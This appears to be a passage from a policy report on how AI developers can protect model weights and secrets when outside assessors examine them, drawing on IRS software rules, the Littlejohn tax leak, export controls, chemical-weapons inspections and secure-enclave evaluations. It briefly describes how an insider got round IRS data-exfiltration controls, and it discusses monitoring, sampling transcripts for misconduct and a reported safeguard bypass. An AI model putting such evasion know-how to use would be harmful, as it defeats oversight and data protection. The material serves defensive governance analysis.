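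| Place | The IRS must keep software in a secure place. Source code must stay at the owner's place of business unless the owner agrees or a court orders otherwise | The IRS can take the runnable program away |
| Copies | The IRS may make only the copies it needs for the analysis. It must number them and certify that there are no others | The IRS may not know about an unauthorised copy |
| Return | The IRS must return all copies and permanently delete any on its machines. Everyone who had access must certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have returned everything and that nobody made further copies | A dishonest person can sign a false certificate |
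| Outside experts | They must agree not to disclose the software improperly, and not to help develop software with a similar purpose for two years | IRS employees do not have to sign, and the statute does not state when the two years begin |

The rule on where source code is examined probably gives the owner the most protection. The examiner goes to where the code is kept, and the owner must provide the equipment needed to analyse it there. The owner can therefore control both the building and the machines, though an examiner may worry that the owner is watching the work.

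Software that the IRS obtains also counts as return information, so the confidentiality duty in section 6103 applies to it. An expert who leaks it risks prosecution as well as a lawsuit.

The two-year restriction on outside experts addresses the risk that an expert may remember how the program works even after returning the copies. The software's owner counts as a party to the expert's agreement, which should make the agreement easier for the owner to enforce.

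The restriction bars an expert from developing similar software, but the expert could still review a competitor's program the next day. An AI developer could put the same term in an assessor's contract. This would stop the assessor's staff from going straight to a rival to build models, but they could still assess that rival, so the developer might also want the assessor to use separate teams for the two companies.

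### The Littlejohn leak

In the largest known leak from the IRS, a contractor with authorised access stole tax returns rather than source code. Charles Littlejohn worked on IRS contracts for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, at various times between 2008 and 2013. In 2017 he applied to work there again in order to obtain and leak President Donald Trump's tax returns. The firm rehired him that September, and by February 2018 he again had access to unmasked records, which showed whom they belonged to.

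Prosecutors described the theft in a court filing, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Government Recommends Maximum Sentence for Former IRS Contractor* (2024). Littlejohn searched the IRS database using broad terms that would return Trump's records, because searching for Trump directly might have attracted attention. IRS systems could detect and block large downloads and uploads, but he got around these controls on 30 November 2018 by uploading the data to a private website he controlled. He then downloaded it to his own computer and kept copies on several devices, including an iPod he had set up as a hard drive.

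He gave Trump's records to The New York Times between August and October 2019. In July and August 2020 he used the same method to steal the records of thousands of the country's wealthiest people, including some records more than 15 years old. This time he used two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) and destroyed them afterwards. He sent the data by post to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, on a password-protected device and supplied the password separately, as HMRC had planned to do with its lost discs.

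In their account, prosecutors mention no alarm during either theft. The New York Times published its first article on Trump's taxes in September 2020, 22 months after the first upload. ProPublica began publishing in June 2021, about ten months after the second theft. Prosecutors charged Littlejohn in September 2023, almost five years after he first took data.

He made the investigation harder by cancelling the website's registration and deleting nearly all his files from his IRS laptop. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Letter to Court on ProPublica Sentencing* (2024) stresses how difficult it was for investigators to identify him.

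Estimates of the number of victims vary. According to the appeal ruling in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn*, Littlejohn stole the records of about 7,600 wealthy people and 600 entities for ProPublica. ProPublica used data about at least 152 of the victims in roughly 50 articles. But the IRS has determined that the breach affected about 406,000 taxpayers, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*, which is about 50 times the court's figure. The Treasury does not explain the difference, but the higher number may include people and businesses who appear in someone else's records.

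### The cost to Littlejohn, Booz Allen and the government

Littlejohn pleaded guilty in October 2023 to one count of unauthorised disclosure. A draft report for the court put the recommended sentence at four to ten months. Prosecutors objected that the recommendation would have been the same if he had leaked a single return. They asked for five years, the maximum for one count. The judge had said she was "perplexed" that they had not brought more charges.

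In January 2024 the judge sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him $5,000. An appeals court upheld the sentence in July 2026. The Washington Free Beacon's *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info* gives his scheduled release date as 8 August 2027.

His sentence was much heavier than those in two earlier leaks of confidential financial reports. Prosecutors told the court that an IRS analyst had received probation for one leak and a Treasury employee six months in prison for the other. The courts imposed those sentences in 2020 and 2021, after his first theft, so neither could have influenced his original plan.

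Booz Allen faced no comparable penalty until January 2026, when the Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with the firm. The contracts were worth $4.8 million a year and had total obligations of $21 million. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the firm of failing to protect taxpayers' data adequately. Booz Allen told FedScoop that it was surprised, and that its help with the investigation had led to Littlejohn's prosecution.

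The Treasury's statement does not identify the safeguards Booz Allen lacked. The firm rehired Littlejohn, but he took the data from an IRS database through a gap in the IRS's own controls, so the IRS appears to bear much of the responsibility. A court may examine the firm's share, because Senator Rick Scott, whose returns Littlejohn leaked, is pursuing a negligence claim against Booz Allen in Florida (Law360, *Sen. Scott Can Trim Booz Allen Tax Info Leak Suit, Judge Says*).

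Victims have also sought money from the government. *The Trump DOJ Quietly Intervened to Ink a Huge Payout* (Asher-Schapiro, Kroll and Mierjeski, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had agreed to pay $500,000 to a golf professional at one of Trump's clubs, which it described as 250 times what the law calls for. That implies a legal amount of $2,000, or $1,000 each for the disclosures to The New York Times and ProPublica. Two political appointees approved the deal, reportedly without the usual consultation with IRS lawyers. The reporters work for ProPublica, which has a stake in the story because it received some of the leaked data. Even if their account is right, such an unusual settlement is a poor guide to what a custodian would normally pay.

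Even at the statutory minimum of $1,000 each, 406,000 victims would be entitled to $406 million. It is less clear whether the government owes that money, because the law treats leaks by federal employees differently from leaks by others, and Littlejohn worked for a contractor.

### The controls that were missing

Publication 1075 could not have prevented the thefts, because it covers tax data held by outside agencies and Littlejohn used the IRS's own database. After ProPublica's first articles, the IRS tightened access to one of its main research databases. It removed nearly all users and made them justify their access again, which cut the number of users by about a quarter. It also masked more data, kept copies of searches and their results, and required senior approval to download data to an external drive.

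Some of these changes might have stopped Littlejohn or helped investigators find him sooner. But the restriction on external drives would not have stopped the original thefts, because he used a website.

In February 2024, more than five years after his first upload, the IRS still could not adequately detect or prevent the removal of data from some sensitive systems, according to *Assessment of Processes to Grant Access to Sensitive Systems* (2024), a report by TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general. TIGTA had issued seven reports since 2002 on deficiencies in the IRS's audit trails, the logs that record what users do. One newer tool blocked personal data in outgoing emails and web traffic, but it scanned only unencrypted transmissions, so a thief who encrypted the data first might have avoided it.

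TIGTA also found that the IRS had not enforced some of its own decisions to deny access. In July 2023, 5,068 contractors could use at least one of the 276 sensitive systems TIGTA examined. Nineteen of them had unfavourable results in their latest background checks. The IRS had notified the officials responsible for all 19 that it was denying access, but those officials had not removed it. Eleven of the 19 later received favourable results. TIGTA did not test whether any of the 19 had taken data.

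Another 279 people still had accounts on sensitive systems although the IRS had recorded them as having left, in one case 502 days earlier. The IRS had cut off their network access, which made the accounts much harder to use. It accepted TIGTA's recommendations but objected to how TIGTA described its security.

GAO found a similar backlog. By March 2023, the IRS had not implemented 77 (17 per cent) of the 451 recommendations on protecting taxpayer data that GAO had made since the 2010 financial year. Five had been open for more than seven years. GAO also found seven tax processing systems missing from an inventory that the IRS uses for monitoring. By May 2026, the IRS had added only two of them.

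Training was another weakness. Only 66 per cent of the roughly 14,000 contractors assigned a course on insider threats in the 2021 financial year completed it. The IRS has since set a target of 90 per cent for mandatory contractor training. This weakness probably mattered little in Littlejohn's case, because he had received regular training on how to protect tax data and on the penalties for leaking it, and he knowingly broke the rules.

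### Penalties against an insider

A penalty can deter an insider only if they expect to get caught. If someone thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of receiving a five-year sentence, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 60 months, or six months. Doubling the sentence would raise it to 12 months, but increasing the chance of getting caught to 50 per cent would raise it to 30. Few people make this calculation explicitly, but it shows why better logs may deter more leaks than longer sentences.

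Despite Littlejohn's case, the threat of prison may well deter most of the tens of thousands of people who have access to sensitive IRS systems. Prosecutors said the scale of his leak appeared to be unparalleled in the agency's history. The deterrent effect is hard to measure, though, because nobody can count the leaks that people decided against, and some actual leaks may have gone unnoticed.

The threat of prison did not deter someone who took the job to leak data and believed he was serving the public. Prison also could not undo the disclosure. The appeals court noted that ProPublica still had unpublished records about other taxpayers, who could not know whether it would use them.

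Technical limits work whatever the insider's motives are. If the machines with access to the database could have connected only to approved addresses, Littlejohn could not have uploaded the records to his own website. If he had received only masked records, the president's would have been much harder to identify. A check on search terms would probably have missed his broad queries, but a check on the results could have flagged that a consultant had retrieved the president's tax returns.

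Such checks are easier when few people have access. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of users each day. With the 91,661 users that TIGTA counted, staff would investigate about 92 false alarms a day. With 20 named analysts, they would see one about every 50 days and could investigate each one thoroughly. A list of names like the one section 7612 requires would therefore help an AI developer monitor an assessor's work as well as vet the people doing it.

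Technical limits work best for large files such as model weights. A single tax return is short enough to copy by hand, and an assessor can remember know-how without copying anything. Once an assessor has legitimately read such a secret, the developer must rely mainly on the assessor's honesty, the threat of punishment and restrictions on the assessor's later work.

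## How export control and weapons inspections protect company secrets

A developer can rely less on an assessor's honesty by showing the assessor less. Weapons inspection rules let a company hide unrelated secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. Export control officials also inspect companies, and their rules may directly affect an AI assessment by forbidding the developer to share a model with some of the assessor's staff.

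### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of technology with both military and civilian uses. Its officials may visit foreign buyers to carry out what BIS calls end-use checks. Before BIS grants a licence, they may check that the buyer's business is genuine. After delivery, they may check that the item arrived and that the buyer is using it as promised.

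Each check concerns one export transaction, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. Officials collect information about the export and then inspect in person. They can usually settle the matter by looking at the item, its serial number and the records of its use, so they have little reason to take away more than notes and copies of documents.

A developer could check on an assessor in the same way, before sending it any weights and again during the test. The second check would be weaker evidence than it is for hardware, because someone could have copied the weights and left the original file in place.

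The checks also depend on choosing the right places to visit. Commerce Department OIG (2026) audited controls on exports to Russia and Belarus and found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments, recorded the results of its checks and acted against possible violators.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises inspections and lets the U.S. Commerce Department demand records from anyone subject to the law. The confidentiality rules in the U.S. Code section *Enforcement* require the department to withhold from the public what it learns through licence applications, inspections and investigations, so a competitor can't obtain it with a freedom of information request.

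Within the government, the information can travel further:

- The Commerce Secretary may release it in the national interest.
- The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand it, and the full committee can vote to disclose it.
- Agencies that enforce export controls must share relevant information with one another, and other agencies may receive it case by case.

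Unlike the tax code's rules for software, the confidentiality rules do not require the government to give the company a list of everyone who will see its secrets. A developer that needed a licence to show its model to a foreign assessor would therefore give details of the model and the test to an unknown number of officials.

### Deemed exports and encrypted transfers

A company exports technology when it sends it abroad or reveals it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A deemed re-export occurs when someone outside the United States reveals the technology to a citizen of a third country.

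The deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under a 2016 BIS rule, a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is a theoretical chance of access. Deemed exports also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read.

Weights are at least as hard to read as object code, so a developer might argue that the same exclusion applies to them. The essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the whole working model. No court appears to have settled the question.

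Encryption can delay the point at which sharing technology counts as an export. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, nobody else has the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A foreign person who holds only the encrypted file has not received the technology.

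The exemption does not cover the key, so a developer that needs a licence to give someone the weights also needs equivalent permission to give them a key that it knows will unlock those weights. Releasing the key is therefore the step to control under both export law and good custody practice.

### Controls on weights since 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first export control specifically on model weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered some advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that it left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule also let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights without a licence,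 except to countries under an arms embargo.

The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) confirmed that the rule had still not been rescinded a year later.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.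 It could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security explains that such letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

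The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think BIS lacks that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but its restrictions covered foreigners from every country.

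The government could answer that access to a model amounts to a release because a rival can distil the model by using it heavily. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

That argument was of little use to anyone who needed the models during the 18-day episode in June. Anthropic complied on the first evening, and a customer with employees in Canada did not sue until 23 June. On 26 June, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement, including the part covering deemed exports, on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

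The 2025 control formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes the classification for model weights. The rule restricts supplies of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the old position on remote use without overturning it.

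As of early December 2026, US export rules therefore have no control specific to model weights. General restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military uses still apply, and the government could send another letter at any time.

### A British assessor with an international team

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in California and asks a London assessor to examine them. The assessor's team consists of a British citizen, an Indian citizen who is now a permanent resident of the UK, a Chinese citizen on a temporary British visa, and an American. For deemed exports, the first two count as British and the third as Chinese. The American is not a foreign person.

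The team could query the model from London, visit California to examine the weights, or receive a copy of them. The table shows whether the developer would probably need a licence for each option today, under a future rule that controls weights and covers deemed exports, and under an order like the one in June.

| Route | Today | With a control on weights | Under an order like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
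| The team queries the model from London | No | No, on BIS's traditional view | Yes, for the three foreign members |
| The team examines the weights in California | Usually no | Yes, for the three foreign members, according to the country each counts as | Yes, for the same three |
| The developer sends an encrypted copy to London and keeps the key | No | No, if the encryption meets the conditions | Probably no, but untested |
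| The developer sends the key and the team opens the copy | Usually no | Yes, for the UK, and separately for the Chinese member | Yes |

Once the developer sends the key, the decrypted weights are in London, so the developer has exported them to the UK even if only the American opens the file. If the Chinese colleague also opens it, that is a deemed re-export to China.

Sharing activations and gradients gives an assessor more access than answering queries but less than handing over a copy of the model. They reveal much more about a model's design than its answers do, so BIS might treat a full stream of them as a release of technology. If weights were subject to export control, a developer would be wise to ask BIS before sharing activations or gradients.

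The Harvard essay describes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a model's output could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something on the control list. The June order did not take this approach. But assessors are more likely than ordinary users to receive such an output, because they deliberately ask models with their safeguards off for dangerous technical details. If Rozenshtein is right, sharing the transcript with a foreign colleague could be an export.

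The developer and the assessor can prepare by recording each team member's relevant citizenship and residency before the work starts, and by giving each person a separate account. If a new order arrived, the developer could suspend some accounts instead of stopping the whole assessment. Choosing staff by nationality is harder for a British employer, because British equality law generally forbids it.

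The June order had no known exception for foreign assessors. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the order would have barred its British staff from continuing that work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries.

External assessors can lose access to models even without a legal ban. In September, after the restrictions had ended, Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although similar American organisations received it. British officials worried about growing protectionism, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, but nobody has confirmed the reason. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

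### Secrecy under the Chemical Weapons Convention

BIS also escorts international inspectors through American chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used in products such as pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore inspects private companies as well as military sites. An inspector may come from a country with competing firms, and could learn a lot from a reactor's temperature, a catalyst or a list of customers.

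With some exceptions, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts confidential business information that the government obtains under the Chemical Weapons Convention from freedom of information requests. But the government passes such information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) under a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, so a company's secrets also depend on how well the OPCW protects them.

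Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that still lets them do their job. The OPCW classifies confidential material as restricted, protected or highly protected, and staff may see it only if they need it for their work. Where possible, staff store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

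Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there until the next visit. An AI developer could likewise keep its security documents on its premises, where an assessor would reread them each year instead of keeping copies in its own office.

Governments also have some control over who sees their confidential information. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country. A government can also reject a proposed inspector when it receives the list of names, a stronger right than the US tax code gives a software owner, but it cannot remove an inspector once an inspection is under way. A developer could accept similar terms by vetting an assessor's staff once a year and giving up the right to exclude individuals from a particular test, so that it could not use a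 late objection to keep out a critic.

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW's head can discipline someone who leaks and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a court can try them. The treaty also provides for a commission to settle disputes between a government and the OPCW over breaches. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret might get no compensation from it. AI developers can negotiate better terms by contract.

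### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected country shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under an arrangement called managed access. The most detailed rules apply to challenge inspections, in which one member country demands an inspection of a site in another because it suspects a violation. The inspected country negotiates with the inspectors over how much they will see. Each of its main options for limiting access has a close equivalent in AI.

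| Measure | At a chemical site | In an AI assessment | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrouding | Staff cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers | The developer redacts unrelated parts of a security document | The inspected party chooses what to cover |
| Random selective access | Inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings | The assessor chooses which transcripts to read | Inspectors may miss a rare violation |
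| On-site analysis | Inspectors test samples at the site with their own equipment | The assessor runs its program next to the model | The equipment may be less capable than a full laboratory |
| Limited results | The analysis shows only whether listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present | The assessor takes away a score and no activations | The result says nothing about an unlisted danger |
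| Individual access | In exceptional cases, only certain inspectors enter an area | One named assessor reads the document | Colleagues cannot check that person's judgement |

A secure enclave is a technical version of the same idea.

Analyzing samples on site protects both the company and the inspectors. The company's representatives can watch the analysis and keep part of each sample, so they can challenge a mistaken result. The inspectors bring approved equipment, so they don't have to trust the company's. If the inspectors need a better laboratory, they can send samples to one the OPCW has approved, but then more people handle material that could reveal how the company makes its products.

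Random selection works because the company does not know in advance where the inspectors will look. Suppose a site has *N* buildings, *k* of them contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors choose *n* at random. The chance that they enter at least one of the *k* buildings is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If inspectors enter five of 20 buildings, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding a violation confined to one building and about a 60 per cent chance of finding one that involves three.

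The same formula applies to an assessor who reads 200 of a developer's 10,000 transcripts, chosen at random. If 100 of the 10,000 show misconduct, the assessor has about an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only five do, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Random selection is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a developer routinely follows its own rules, but it is unlikely to find a rare and serious incident.

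### The attempt to hack the OPCW

In April 2018, the OPCW was dealing with two politically charged cases. One was the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, which the British government blamed on Russia. The other was a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, whose government was allied with Russia.

On 10 April, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They hired a car and parked it at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained hidden equipment for breaking into wireless networks. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, the day after the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison.

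The Dutch government expelled the men that day and made the case public in October. It said they had planned to travel on to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia denied wrongdoing and called the visit routine.

The officers targeted the OPCW because of what it was investigating, and nothing suggests that they wanted chemical companies' secrets. Still, anyone inside its network might have found other confidential material. An AI assessor may also become a target once it examines serious incidents, even if it holds no model weights. The planned trip to Spiez suggests that attackers will also consider an assessor's subcontractors.

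Limiting what inspectors take away helps protect company secrets, because hackers can't steal a document from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) if it never left a locked cabinet at the plant. The threat of prison gave very little protection against the Russian intelligence officers caught trying to hack the OPCW in April 2018. They had diplomatic passports and went home. American prosecutors charged them that October, but Russia was never likely to hand them over.

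### How shielding could hide a violation

A government that is making chemical weapons could claim that the incriminating equipment is a trade secret and cover it up. It also has time to prepare, because in a challenge inspection it can wait up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after the inspectors arrive before letting them into the site.

The treaty lets a government hide an object from inspectors, but a government that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. During the delay, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member countries, then considers whether anyone broke the treaty.

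"Every reasonable effort" is open to dispute, and the phrase has not been tested in a challenge inspection, because no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW's thousands of routine inspections at industrial sites show that companies can operate under the system, but not that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

Inspectors can also miss what a country never declares. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. The Salisbury nerve agent attack followed less than six months later. If Britain is right that Russia was responsible, Russia didn't need to shroud anything during inspections, because the list inspectors were checking was incomplete.

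An AI developer could mislead an assessor by redacting the paragraph that matters or by never mentioning a model that it uses only internally. An assessor can guard against misleading redactions by asking for another form of proof whenever the developer withholds something. If the developer won't show its monitoring rules, for example, it could let the assessor send test messages through the monitoring system and count how many the system catches. To guard against undisclosed models, the assessor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as records of computing use or interviews with staff the assessor chooses.

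Four and a half days would also be far too long for computer records, which someone can alter in seconds. The developer should therefore give the assessor hashes of the relevant logs before access negotiations begin. The hashes would serve the same purpose as watching the exits.

Managed access suits AI assessments with a definite question better than open-ended ones. Chemical inspectors can limit their analysis to a list of known chemicals and still do most of their job. An assessor checking whether a developer deleted certain data or followed its own security policy has a similarly definite question. An assessor looking for unknown dangers in a new model does not know in advance which details are irrelevant, so the assessor and developer will find it much harder to agree on what the developer may hide.

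The OPCW can report poor cooperation to a council of governments. Most AI assessors have no such body to report to, but they can insist on the right to say publicly what the developer withheld and which conclusions they could not reach as a result. If they lack that right, readers could mistake a heavily restricted assessment for a clean result.

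## Running evaluations inside secure enclaves

Managed access depends on people to hide the right things and leave the rest visible. A secure enclave can do part of this in hardware. The developer loads its model into a protected computer, the assessor loads its test, and neither can read the other's material. In August 2026, Google and its partners announced the first such test on a company's proprietary model. Within weeks, two research teams published new ways to break the types of enclave that these tests rely on.

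### How an enclave works

An ordinary computer has to decrypt a file to work on it, so whoever controls the computer can usually read the file. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes enclaves as a way to prevent this. According to ANSSI, the user no longer has to trust the machine's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The user still has to trust the chip and the programs inside the enclave.

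Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the Google test. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. An operator who reads the memory from outside should therefore see only scrambled data.

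The parties also need to know what software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer calculates a hash of the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. These hashes, called measurements, identify the whole stack, and altering any layer would change them.

For attestation, an outside party sends the enclave a fresh random number, *n*. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurements *m*, and a public key *pk* that the enclave generated when it started. In simplified form:

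σ = Sign(*s*, *m* ‖ *pk* ‖ *n*)

Here *s* is the chip's private key and σ is the signature. Before sending any secrets, the outside party checks that:

- the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates;
- *n* is the number it just sent, so nobody is replaying an old report;
- *m* has the value expected for the software it approved.

If all three checks succeed, the party encrypts its data so that only the private key matching *pk*, which exists only inside the enclave, can decrypt it. The developer can release its weights this way, and the assessor can release its questions.

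The measurements are of little use unless the parties know which software produces them. Ideally, every layer is open source, and anyone who rebuilds it gets an identical file with the same hash. Without such reproducible builds, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not what that software is. One honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution, so not every user has to rebuild the software.

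The chip's own firmware is closed source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for it. But every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator should not be able to alter it to attack just one of them. Users can also refuse chips whose firmware is older than a version they choose.

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Anthropic describes two approaches in a white paper on confidential inference. One uses an AI chip with built-in enclave support, and the other connects the AI chip to an enclave on the main processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with built-in enclave support.

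### Keeping two parties' secrets apart

In its basic form, a secure enclave protects one customer from the cloud company. In an evaluation, the enclave must also protect the developer and the assessor from each other, since they share the machine.

Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing how much they own. The two can agree on a short open-source program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the enclave's attestation, then sends in a bank balance.

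AI evaluations are harder to run in an enclave because the programs may be secret, as well as the model and test data. The developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model works, and the assessor's grading code can reveal what the test checks for. But neither party should approve a program it cannot read, because that program might copy everything out of the enclave.

Their solution lets each party redact parts of its code but restricts what those parts can do. A neural network consists largely of basic operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which are available in open-source libraries. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted code calls only operations on an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the assessor can accept code it cannot read.

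### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI was the assessor. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed this set, which covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPU. The processor used TDX, Intel's technology for turning a whole virtual machine into an enclave.

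Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, the assessor gathers its prompts and grading code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party launches and pays for the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gains no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software.
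4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to work with.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reviews and approves the other's code, with confirmation from syft-restrict that the redacted parts call only approved operations.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

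In the pilot, AVERI alone could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers themselves.

| Item | What Google could see | What AVERI could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything, as the owner | Nothing |
| Code that runs the model | Everything | Only part of it |
| Test prompts | Nothing | Everything |
| Model's answers | Nothing | Everything |
| Findings | A confidential report from AVERI | Everything |

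AVERI's report to Google contained qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed. Even in a confidential report, telling Google which question drew a dangerous answer makes the answer easier to fix but means the question is no longer secret.

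The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately evaluated the same model with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see these prompts or the responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect such protection to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

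### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained, and nobody could check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this limitation beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also could not fully verify the operating system inside the enclave. Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider cannot reproduce it exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

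Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the uninspected code and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that runs the machine, but here that company was also the one being tested. If Google had been determined to read the prompts, AVERI would have had much less protection than the term "double-blind" suggests.

Accidental leaks of test questions into training data are a more realistic worry, and the pilot handled them much better. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models, which they read as strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of them. In the pilot, Google's ordinary systems never received readable prompts, so employees had none to copy into training data by mistake.

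Flash-Lite was also an easy model to start with. It was the fastest and cheapest in its family, it had been generally available for more than a year, and its weights fitted on one GPU. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them.

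Their report does not describe a check that the weights in the enclave matched those Google serves to customers. AVERI could have checked roughly by sending harmless questions to both versions and comparing the answers. That would probably reveal a completely different model, but might miss a small change designed to improve the test results.

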